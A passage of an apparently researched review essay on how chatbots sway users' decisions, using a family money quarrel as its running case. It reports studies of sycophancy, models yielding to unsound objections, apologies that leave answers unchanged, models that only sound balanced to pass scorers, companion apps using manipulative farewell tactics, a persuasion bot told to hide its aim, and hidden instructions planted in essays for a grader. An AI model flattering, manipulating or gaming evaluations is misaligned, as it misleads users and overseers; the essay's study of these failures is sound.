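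*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) describes a method in which the user ranks the arguments and a formula turns the ranking into base scores. Ranking is probably easier than choosing scores directly, because people can say that loyalty matters more to them than money without deciding whether it deserves 0.7. But a ranking can only capture what the user values, and cannot settle the facts.

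Persistence can also raise a score. Under DF-QuAD, five supporters that score 0.3 each combine to 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, slightly more than one supporter at 0.8. A user who describes the same disappointment in five ways could therefore build a strong case for the break, unless the system recognises the repetition. This can happen unintentionally, as when the user and the system spend ten turns listing the brother's failings.

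*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* suggests restricting who may add evidence and giving more weight to trusted sources. Neither safeguard helps much in a private quarrel, where the user is the only source of evidence. Hong and colleagues also warn of deliberate manipulation, such as a student hiding instructions to the grading system inside an essay.

Few studies have tested these systems with ordinary users. Freedman and colleagues left human evaluation to future work, and Hong and colleagues had people rate CAELF's feedback but not challenge it. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public website where anyone can inspect an argument graph for a yes-or-no question and contest its mistakes. The website makes a proper trial possible, but a site like this attracts people who want to examine a graph. The user with the brother came for advice, and might find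 it easier to answer one question about the most important argument: "Did he ever agree to pay you back?"

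## The case for changing the model's own behaviour

Before giving any advice, a chatbot could ask every user who describes a family quarrel over money, "Did he ever agree to pay you back?" It would not need an argument graph to do this. Designers who favour this approach would put the protection in the replies because everybody reads them. They expect that most people will never open a panel, edit an assumption or turn on a study mode, and that those who do would often have questioned the advice anyway.

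Changing the model's behaviour would also prevent problems earlier than a display could. A display can show that the system has assumed a loan, but a better-behaved model would have asked first. But the user then has to rely on the developer to decide how a good adviser talks and to get the model to talk that way.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the standards they set for their models. OpenAI ranks its instructions by how easily others can override them. In the February version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a user must explicitly ask to change a "user-level" default, but context alone can override a "guideline". For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI prefers guidelines wherever possible, to give users more control and avoid being paternalistic.

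The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quotes a version of OpenAI's Model Spec as aiming for a model that is a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that hands out praise. According to the commentary *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, the rules against sycophancy and for an objective point of view are user-level defaults, while the rule about stating assumptions is only a guideline.

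A user who wants flattery can therefore ask for it, and the rule that matters most in the brother's case is the easiest to override. If someone types short, angry messages, the model might infer from the tone that they don't want to be asked what the money was for. OpenAI accepts this kind of drawback on principle, citing human autonomy and intellectual freedom in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

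The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a firmer rule against encouraging delusions or mania. It is set at "root" level, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can override it. The model should affirm what a user feels without affirming or escalating anything ungrounded. This rule would have helped Allan Brooks more than the user with the brother, because that user's belief in a broken promise is an ordinary mistake, not a delusion. In a milder example from the document, a user hates a coworker for typing slowly. OpenAI approves of a reply that calls this frustrating and disapproves of one that mocks the coworker.

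Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. An independent summary with the same title lists honesty requirements that include avoiding manipulation and "epistemic cowardice", roughly giving evasive answers to avoid a disagreement. Claude's helpfulness should come from care for people and not from a drive to please them. Anthropic considers excessive caution as real a risk as harm or dishonesty, so it presumably would not want Claude to question every premise.

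A model can fail to meet a standard its developer has published. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic describes the constitution as a crucial part of training but accepts that Claude's replies might not always live up to it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this. OpenAI withdrew the update and, according to Peters in The Verge, blamed the weight it had given to short-term feedback.

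In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report OpenAI's own test of how well its models follow the rules. GPT-4o complied in 72% of 596 short conversations and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, while two later models scored 84% and 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because the test gives every rule equal weight. The test also uses simple, everyday requests and leaves longer conversations to future versions, so it is a poor guide to how a model behaves forty turns into a conversation.

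### Giving way to the right objections

Like the essay grader that students could challenge, a chatbot has to tell good objections from bad ones, because accepting every objection is no more useful than rejecting them all.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measure this with a method called signal detection theory. Let H be the share of valid corrections that a model accepts, and F the share of invalid ones. Its ability to tell them apart is

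d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and its bias is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0 and a share of 80% becomes 0.84. A negative bias means that the model gives way easily. Three invented models show why both numbers matter:

| Invented model | Valid corrections accepted | Invalid corrections accepted | d′ | c |
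|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to nearly everyone | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.64 |
| Gives way to hardly anyone | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.64 |
| Weighs the objection | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

A test that counted only how often models abandon correct answers would rank the stubborn model first.

Basta and colleagues tested seven models on questions in subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics, keeping only those that a model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user disagreed, claimed authority, repeated the demand or cited a textbook, but never gave an argument.

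| Model | Gave way to a wrong user | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | 25% or less | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral, three sizes | 53–81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55–97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96–100% | Too close to the limit to estimate |

All the models except the GPT-6 pair accepted at least 79% of valid corrections, but they also accepted many invalid ones. When users cited a textbook, five of the seven models became more likely to give way and four became worse at telling valid corrections from invalid ones, even though the models could not look the book up. The researchers had invented the textbooks cited by users who were wrong. Stronger wording added little, and it backfired with the GPT-6 models.

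Better instructions did not solve the problem. Basta and colleagues told three models to treat the user's word as a reason to check again, and to change an answer only if an argument or fact survived the check. When users claimed authority, Llama gave way to those who were wrong in 11% of conversations, down from 97%, but it also accepted corrections from those who were right in only 38%, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna also became less willing to change its answers, whether the user was right or wrong, and got no better at distinguishing good objections from bad. Llama did get better at distinguishing them, but compared with a simple warning not to just agree, the instructions helped only when the objection cited a source.

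The instruction would also need changing for personal advice. A claim such as "We never discussed repayment" rests entirely on the user's word, but unlike the model, the user was there.

Models held firm more reliably when a rule specified what counted as proof. In a second experiment, they acted as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never broke the rule, including Llama, which in the first experiment had given in to almost every user who was wrong. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for questions like how much loyalty someone owes a brother.

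Some objections attack the basis of any advice. A user might say that obligations to family are only a social convention, so the brother's side doesn't matter. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) put philosophical challenges of this sort to seven models, one of them at two reasoning settings. The models gave up at least part of their position in 23% to 87% of cases, but rarely all of it. Partial concessions are hard to condemn, since some of these arguments are serious philosophy. It is more worrying that, when Au and Noronha continued the argument with four models, the one that had held up best against a single challenge was the most likely to get worse. Tests of one reply may therefore be a poor guide to long conversations.

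### Apologies that change nothing

A model can also hold its position while sounding as if it has given way. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied this with 14 models and 32,340 responses to simulated objections. They distinguished six types of challenge, which the user with the brother might express like this:

| Type of challenge | What it disputes | Example |
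|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | The truth of a claim | "That's not what happened." |
| Evidence | The grounds for it | "What are you basing that on?" |
| Competence | The model's ability | "Your reasoning doesn't follow." |
| Established knowledge | Its fit with expert opinion | "Family therapists don't recommend that." |
| Role | The model's right to advise | "You're not qualified to tell me this." |
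| Accountability | The consequences | "That advice could split up my family." |

They then labelled each response on four layers:

- **The claim:** the model maintains, softens, abandons or replaces it.
- **Authority:** the model keeps it, refers the user to an outside expert or source, or yields to the user.
- **Social manner:** the model validates the user, stays neutral or pushes back.
- **Support:** the model offers a bare assertion, some reasoning, a general appeal to authority or a named source.

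A model might reply, "You're right, and I'm sorry. I should have considered what your family means to you. It's still important to protect your boundaries." It has validated the user and apologised, but it has kept its claim and its authority without giving a reason.

Replies with this mixture are common. The models validated the user in 85% of responses and maintained their original claim in 65%. They softened it in 18%, abandoned it in 15% and replaced it in under 2%. Alnasser and colleagues conclude that apology and validation accompany an unchanged claim as often as a revised one. This slightly understates their result for apologies, because models maintained their claim 59% of the time when they apologised, compared with 68% when they did not. An apology is therefore only a weak sign that the claim has changed. Models also apologised more when the user objected more forcefully.

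The models were often right to keep their answers, since the simulated users objected whatever the model had said and brought no new evidence, and about 96% of the models' initial answers to factual questions were correct. The problem is that the models apologised without changing their answers. Alnasser and colleagues worry that users will read an apology as a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered, though they did not test how real users interpret these replies.

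When models gave advice, the type of objection also affected whether they maintained their recommendation. They did so more often than usual when the user questioned its grounds, and less often when the user denied their right to advise. A user who asks for reasons may receive good ones, but if denying the model's right to advise works better than questioning its recommendation, users will learn the wrong way to object.

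When challenged on their advice, the models referred users elsewhere in 57% of responses about health and 49% about law. The rate was under 15% for politics and religion, which have no obvious professional to consult. The seven subjects did not include family quarrels, which also have no obvious professional to consult.

Differences between models give some support to the case for changing their behaviour. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of responses and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%, but the overall pattern did not follow capability. Alnasser and colleagues attribute the pattern to training choices, which a developer can revise.

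### Premises that nobody disputes

The user with the brother never objected to the idea of a loan, so the model would have had to question it unprompted.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether models challenge false claims, using about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. Each claim was worded in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence in its favour. Reasoning models, which work through a question before replying, left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged on average, and 37% to 70% when the wording was strongest.

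Turning reasoning on improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. It also made the models less likely to stay neutral, and so more definite when they were wrong. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before supporting the claim. In 43%, it had presented evidence selectively, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. Users could contest a model's answers more easily if it told them its doubts.

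The strongest wording exaggerates the problem, since someone who demands an article supporting a claim has asked for one side. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But all the claims had answers that a model could know. A model couldn't work out from general knowledge whether 3,000 dollars between two siblings was a gift, so it would have to recognise that it didn't know and ask.

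### Rewarding support for independence

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, turn respect for autonomy into a score. Four small AI models rate a reply from 1 to 5 for how far it supports the user's autonomy, encourages dependency, applies pressure and offers support. The total is

U = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness.

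Suppose the user asks again whether cutting off their brother is right. "You're completely right, and you can always come to me when you doubt it" might get 2 for autonomy, 5 for dependency, 1 for coercion and 5 for supportiveness, for an overall score of −2.5. "That sounds painful. What would you want to hear from him before you decide?" might get 5, 1, 1 and 4 in the same order, for an overall score of 4.15.

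In the main version, a language model writes five candidate replies, and the system sends the one with the highest score. The model writes one of the five under settings that become more cautious when the user seems vulnerable. Manir and Oates also trained a model on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies, a method called direct preference optimization. The average score was 0.16 for an ordinary fine-tuned model, 0.34 with this training and 0.41 with selection.

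Most of the gain from selection came from a reduction in pressure. The average coercion rating fell from 2.05 to 1.89, which accounts for about 0.20 of the 0.25-point improvement. Dependency (2.33 to 2.30) and autonomy (3.79 to 3.81) hardly changed. This is a modest result for a method whose stated aim is "support without dependency".

Even this improvement is uncertain, because the AI models that chose the replies also marked them. The test dialogues came from templates and the language model was very small. One person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the selected one in 14, which could easily be chance. The formula also has no term for accuracy or for fairness to an absent person, so a gentle reply that never questioned the loan could get full marks.

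### Steering a model towards doubt

Other researchers had weakened a model's assumptions about the user by adding directions to its internal state. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used the same method to try to reduce sycophancy. The standard direction for this comes from about 2,000 pairs of flattering and honest answers, and they asked whether ready-made directions for playing a skeptic, a judge or a devil's advocate would work as well.

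The test used philosophical questions on which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. On average, the three roles achieved 68% of the standard method's effect on Google's Gemma and 98% on Alibaba's Qwen. The skeptic direction reduced Gemma's rate of agreement by 9.6 percentage points, from about 60%.

Steering Qwen in random directions also made it agree less, so part of the reduction in its sycophancy may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The roles work inconsistently across models. Steering towards "scientist" reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but Qwen had to be steered away from it.

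Steering towards doubt could also produce the stubborn model from the invented table. To check for this, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. Qwen still answered all 16 correctly when steered with the skeptic or judge direction. The unsteered model also answered all 16 correctly, so the test could have shown that steering made its judgment worse, but not that it made it better.

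One of their examples shows that steering can change a model's tone without changing which answer it chooses. A user posing as the philosopher John Locke argued that people have no innate knowledge. The ordinary version of Gemma flattered the user and agreed, while the steered version replied that it "must respectfully disagree". But when Gemma had to choose between the two answers, it made the same choice with and without steering.

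### AI systems as examiners

These researchers relied heavily on automated scoring because they had tens of thousands of replies, too many to read. Their checks of those scores against human judgment vary a great deal.

| Study | What scored the replies | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and Wolfe | GPT-5 Thinking | Researchers tested the marking criteria on sample replies |
| Alnasser and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | It matched an expert on what happened to the claim in 71% of 320 replies |
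| Basta and colleagues | Software, with an AI judge for unclear replies | Three people coded 100 of the unclear replies and agreed closely with one another |
| Au and Noronha | GPT-4o | It matched a person on whether the model gave way in 78% of 152 replies |
| Sathyanathan and colleagues | An AI judge | It scored 0.93 out of 1 against the majority view of three people on 397 replies |
| Manir and Oates | Four small AI models | One person compared 24 pairs |

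GPT-5 Thinking was both the examiner and the top scorer in OpenAI's test, which is awkward. Llama, the judge for Alnasser and colleagues, gave way to nearly every user who was wrong in the experiment by Basta and colleagues. But labelling a reply is a different task from withstanding pressure, and a second AI judge found the same overall pattern. Llama mainly had trouble telling maintained claims from softened ones. Counting softened claims as maintained would only increase the share of apologies that left the answer largely intact, so that finding is fairly secure.

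### The pull of approval

Training on users' ratings may lead a model to break its developer's own rules, because people tend to rate agreeable replies more highly, including some that *Who's in Charge?* associates with distorted beliefs. The GPT-4o update shows that this can happen even when the company has a written rule against sycophancy.

Developers also benefit when people keep using their products. "Ask your brother what he thought the money was" is good advice that ends the conversation, whereas helping the user plan what to tell the parents keeps it going. But some commercial pressure discourages flattery. Participants in the experiment with investment and sharing decisions enjoyed the more sycophantic model less, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days, saying sycophantic interactions could be unsettling and distressing.

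A model that only sounds balanced could also pass its developer's tests. Training rewards whatever the scorer can detect, and an apology, a phrase such as "you may see this differently" and a closing question are all easy to detect. A researcher can check whether the balance is real by raising a sound objection and an unsound one in the same tone, then seeing whether only the sound one changes the model's advice. The user with the brother can't run this test, because they have only one conversation and don't know which of their objections are sound. They also couldn't tell if an update had made the model more agreeable.

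## The case for making it easy to leave

Some designers think users can step back only so far during a conversation, however well the system behaves, so they would protect users' ability to pause, leave and seek advice elsewhere. Even if a better-behaved chatbot asks at turn twenty-five whether the brother ever agreed to repay the money, the user will answer after spending most of an hour listing the ways he lets people down.

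Questions, panels and argument graphs all keep the user in the chat. They also usually come from the same system whose influence they are meant to limit, which went badly for Allan Brooks. People outside the conversation have not absorbed its framing, and they may know things that neither the user nor the system knows, such as what the brother thought the money was.

The vaccine simulation by Chandra and colleagues suggests that leaving early helps. A naive user who hears one reply in favour of the false claim, then leaves the bot for a source that reports facts impartially, needs five facts on average to return to even odds, because two facts in five still support the false claim. After three such replies, the user needs fifteen.

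A user who quits at the first doubt may also miss good advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with an ordinary model made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

### Four ways to step back

A pause leaves the conversation open. The user might stop at turn fifteen, make dinner and come back less angry. But the transcript will still be there, and the next reply will probably still be about boundaries.

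Ending the session lets the user ask the question afresh in a new chat. The old framing won't carry over unless the system remembers earlier conversations or the user repeats it, for example by opening with "My brother broke his promise to repay me."

Another person can add new information. A friend hears only one side and may agree out of loyalty, so the brother is more useful to ask. A second chatbot is a weaker substitute because different models often give similar answers. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models from several families, asked for a metaphor about time, all gave one of the same two answers.

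The user can also keep the AI and drop the conversation, for instance by filling in a worksheet about the decision.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Ending a session is harder when the system's reply discourages it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer an artificial friend, partner or confidant. Users said goodbye to the chatbot before leaving in 23% of conversations in one set of logs and about 12% in two others, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest conversations.

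The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none, so a company can evidently build a companion app that doesn't manipulate users when they say goodbye.

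The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish. With Flourish included, it would be 31%. The abstract also refers to "real farewells", although no human users took part in this test.

In an experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye when told to. The companion replied with either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative message taken from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

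| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at something more ("before you go...") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to hold the user back by the arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
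| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignores the farewell | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely. When the chatbot pretended to grab one person by the arm, that person offered to come back after eight that evening.

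These delays are modest, and participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had no pressing reason to go. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. It doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship, though the experiment didn't test one.

Market pressure may remove only the clumsier tactics, because the tactic that kept people longest, the hint, carried the least commercial risk. When 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, the pretended restraint and the claim of need made them significantly more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The hint did neither, although people recognised it as manipulative.

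De Freitas and colleagues studied companion apps rather than general assistants such as ChatGPT, and an assistant is unlikely to grab anyone by the arm. But Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues note that chatbots often end a reply by offering several next steps. If the user writes "I should sleep on this" and the system offers to draft the message to the parents first, the offer works rather like the hint. A better reply would be to say goodnight and perhaps mention that nobody has asked the brother about the money yet.

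### Break reminders and companion laws

OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. The feature is voluntary, so the company decides when the suggestion appears and can withdraw it. Lawmakers in California, New York and China have made some reminders compulsory, but for different users and with different wording.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, according to the text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*. The law does not require break reminders for adults. Operators must tell other users that they are talking to a machine only if a reasonable person would be misled, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. An earlier version of the bill, which the committee also analysed, would have required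 operators to give every user a notice every three hours and to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging greater use.

New York's law protects adults too. New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) reproduces the notice rule, which requires telling users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, though the start notice need not appear more than once a day. The rule does not require advising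 users to take a break.

China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

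| | Who gets the regular reminder | How often | What it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours | Take a break; this is not a human |
| New York | Anyone using an AI companion for personal purposes in the state | At the start and at least every three hours | This is not a human |
| China | Users of any age | After every two hours of continuous use | Watch how long you have been using this |

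Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the two-hour reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence. The translated text does not include that condition.

Article 19 of China's rules also requires an easy way to leave. When a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. This seems to prohibit most of the tactics in the table of farewells. Article 21 requires a working complaints channel with deadlines and a reply on the outcome, a fuller process than Brooks got. From January 2027, laws in the US states of Oregon and Washington will restrict messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

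Companies went further than the Chinese measures required. According to Just Security, the country's two largest AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, shut down their customised personas with ten days' notice. Some users had modelled theirs on dead relatives. The measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, but the companies removed personas for adults too. Their users had no say in when or how to leave, which is a poor outcome for a policy meant to protect people's independence.

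The user with the brother would probably get no reminder under any of these laws. California's would not require one because the user is an adult. New York's definition may exclude general assistants like the one they are using, and China's measures cover such an assistant only if the conversation counts as continuing emotional interaction. Just Security calls that boundary murky, since a writing assistant can turn into a confidant.

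A two-hour reminder could also come too late. At ninety seconds a turn, all forty turns take an hour, so the user could send the last message an hour before the reminder was due. A reminder based only on time would also interrupt a long evening of recipe questions but could miss a short conversation that ends a relationship. The system would come closer to what this user needs if it suggested waiting a day before any step that is hard to undo.

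### The objection to "this is not a human"

In *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University objected to compulsory reminders that a chatbot is not human. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they doubt that the reminders will do much for people who knowingly sought out a chatbot, and they think the reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. Someone who turns to a chatbot because nobody else is available already knows it isn't human, and the reminder may make them feel lonelier.

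They also worry about privacy. According to WUWM (2026), they argue that users may confide more when reminded that they are talking to a machine, although what users tell it lacks the protection it would have with a doctor or lawyer.

This opinion paper reports no trial of its own. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, and UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* adds that the risk probably depends on the subject of the conversation. Laestadius calls finding the best way to remind people "a critical research priority". By contrast, an opinion article in Undark (2025) recommends frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations and a route to human support when a user seems at risk.

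The objection applies fully to New York's notice, which says only that the chatbot isn't human. It applies to half of California's, and hardly at all to China's two-hour reminder, which is about time. But another Chinese rule requires providers that notice signs of excessive dependence to show a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI service. The objection fits this rule exactly, because the people who see the notice are the ones Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear it could hurt.

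Designers who have an AI suggest "take a break" also assume that the user has someone else to talk to. The user with the brother could phone a friend, but an isolated person may need the name of someone to call.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a much longer break from AI. They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and a fifth had never used it socially.

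Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. If the groups had started out equally lonely, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would have had about a 53% chance of being less lonely than someone from the one-day group, compared with 50% if the break had no effect. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. People in the two-week group also had more in-person contact and felt more supported. The groups did not differ significantly in emotional state, general well-being or hours worked.

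The result most relevant to advice is that about 8% of the two-week group said in written comments that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Someone who asks a sister for a recipe may also end up telling her about a quarrel. But 42% of the comments described little or no change in social life, and 9% described a change that was mixed or for the worse.

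The effect is small, and Zhao and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect one three times as large. By the end of the break, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, but an analysis that corrected for this gave similar results. Participants knew how long their break was and rated their own loneliness. They had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. An OpenAI grant helped to pay participants, but the company had no role in the design or analysis, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows*.

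At the follow-up, people in the two-week group reported feeling more autonomous and using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference in use. The experiment also did not measure whether people could explain their reasons, which is different from feeling autonomous.

The experiment offers only indirect support for break reminders, because nobody in it received one. Participants had their browsers blocked and were paid up to 80 dollars to stay away, whereas a pop-up neither blocks access nor pays people to leave. De Freitas and colleagues did not test reminders either, so neither experiment shows whether two hours is a better interval than three, or whether people would stop at all. A useful trial would measure how many users leave after a reminder, and whether those who come back the next day are more likely to question the advice they had been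 getting.

### AI without the conversation

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues would change the form of the product because, they argue, a chatbot's design discourages people from contesting its answers. The chatbot usually gives a single answer, and users may not realise they can dispute it because a chat follows the pattern of cooperative question and answer. Users who do realise this must find the right prompt themselves, and even then the answer may hardly change. References can discourage users further by giving the impression that somebody has already checked the answer.

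Older software often made more of the reasoning visible. A spreadsheet shows its assumptions in formulas that anyone can inspect and edit, and a search engine leaves people to compare sources. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues recommend task-specific tools, designs that make room for several perspectives, and institutional safeguards to support them.

For the quarrel, a tool of this kind might be a one-page worksheet. The user would fill in what happened, what each person said about the money and what remains unknown. The AI would then set out, side by side, the cases for keeping a distance, for talking to the brother and for waiting. The worksheet has a last line, which gives the user a natural place to stop. It also has no tone of voice that could please the user, and a friend could read it in two minutes, while forty turns of chat would take much longer.

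The paper is a position piece and does not test such tools against chatbots. Some of the harms it describes, such as fake sexual images, come from what the models can generate and would remain if the interface changed. Developers can also make a chatbot give three answers, and a search engine lets people pick the source they already agree with.

Conversation also has advantages for personal matters. Someone who is upset may find talking easier than filling in boxes, and can bring up things no designer anticipated. A worksheet's designer has to choose the framing in advance. A question about what the two of them had agreed about the money would expose the misunderstanding at once. But if the worksheet were headed "Setting boundaries with family", the user would start with the mistake that the chatbot took several turns to make.

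## Do users resist once they are told?

Worksheets, lists of assumptions and break reminders help only if users act on them, and the five views differ on whether they will. Designers who favour displays expect people to resist influence once they can see it, while those who prefer to change the model suspect that most people will read the notice, think a little less of the chatbot and follow its advice anyway. Four experiments from 2026 tested this by giving only some users a notice about the chatbot's influence. At least one kind of notice worked in three experiments, but the notices mostly failed in the fourth, which is the closest to the brother's case.

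### A warning about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone. The set-up followed Cheng's earlier experiment, except that everyone talked to the agreeable version of GPT-4o and only the banner above the chat differed:

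- One group saw no banner.
- The second group's banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The third group's banner warned that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The fourth group saw the same warning, plus a statement that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two warnings about flattery lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and made it seem less objective and less worth coming back to. But the warnings did not make people feel significantly less in the right about their conflict, or significantly more willing to apologise or make amends. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and cared for as people who saw no banner.

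The paper's title draws a sharper contrast than its results support. The flattery warnings lowered people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 drop in ratings of objectivity. Only the effect on objectivity was statistically significant, but effects this similar in size are weak evidence of a difference. Ibrahim and colleagues had also decided in advance to treat an effect as absent only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and neither flattery warning met that standard for feeling right.

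The result for making amends is firmer, at least for the strongest warning. That warning lowered people's willingness to make amends by 0.01 standard deviations, and the data rule out an increase of more than 0.09. A warning about flattery may make people doubt themselves slightly, but it doesn't seem to make them more willing to apologise. Nobody in the experiment talked to an ordinary chatbot, so the study cannot show how much of the flattery's effect remained despite the warnings.

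### What the chatbot is and what it is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom to rate their support, from 0 to 100, for one of 60 policies, talk to a chatbot for two to six rounds, and then rate their support again. Participants knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, but not that it had been instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

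A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat, then a banner during it. The rest saw the same card, but it also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, its instructions not to reveal that it was persuading them, and the wording of those instructions. Their banner added that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it could not adapt.

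Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, and 97.8% of those who saw it recalled it afterwards, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one.

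When the card disclosed the chatbot's aim and instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. This disclosure was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 issues. People who saw it argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. Leaving early does not explain their resistance, since they wrote slightly more messages than the group with no notice. They also wanted heavier penalties for the campaign, which gives honest campaigners a reason to dislike this disclosure.

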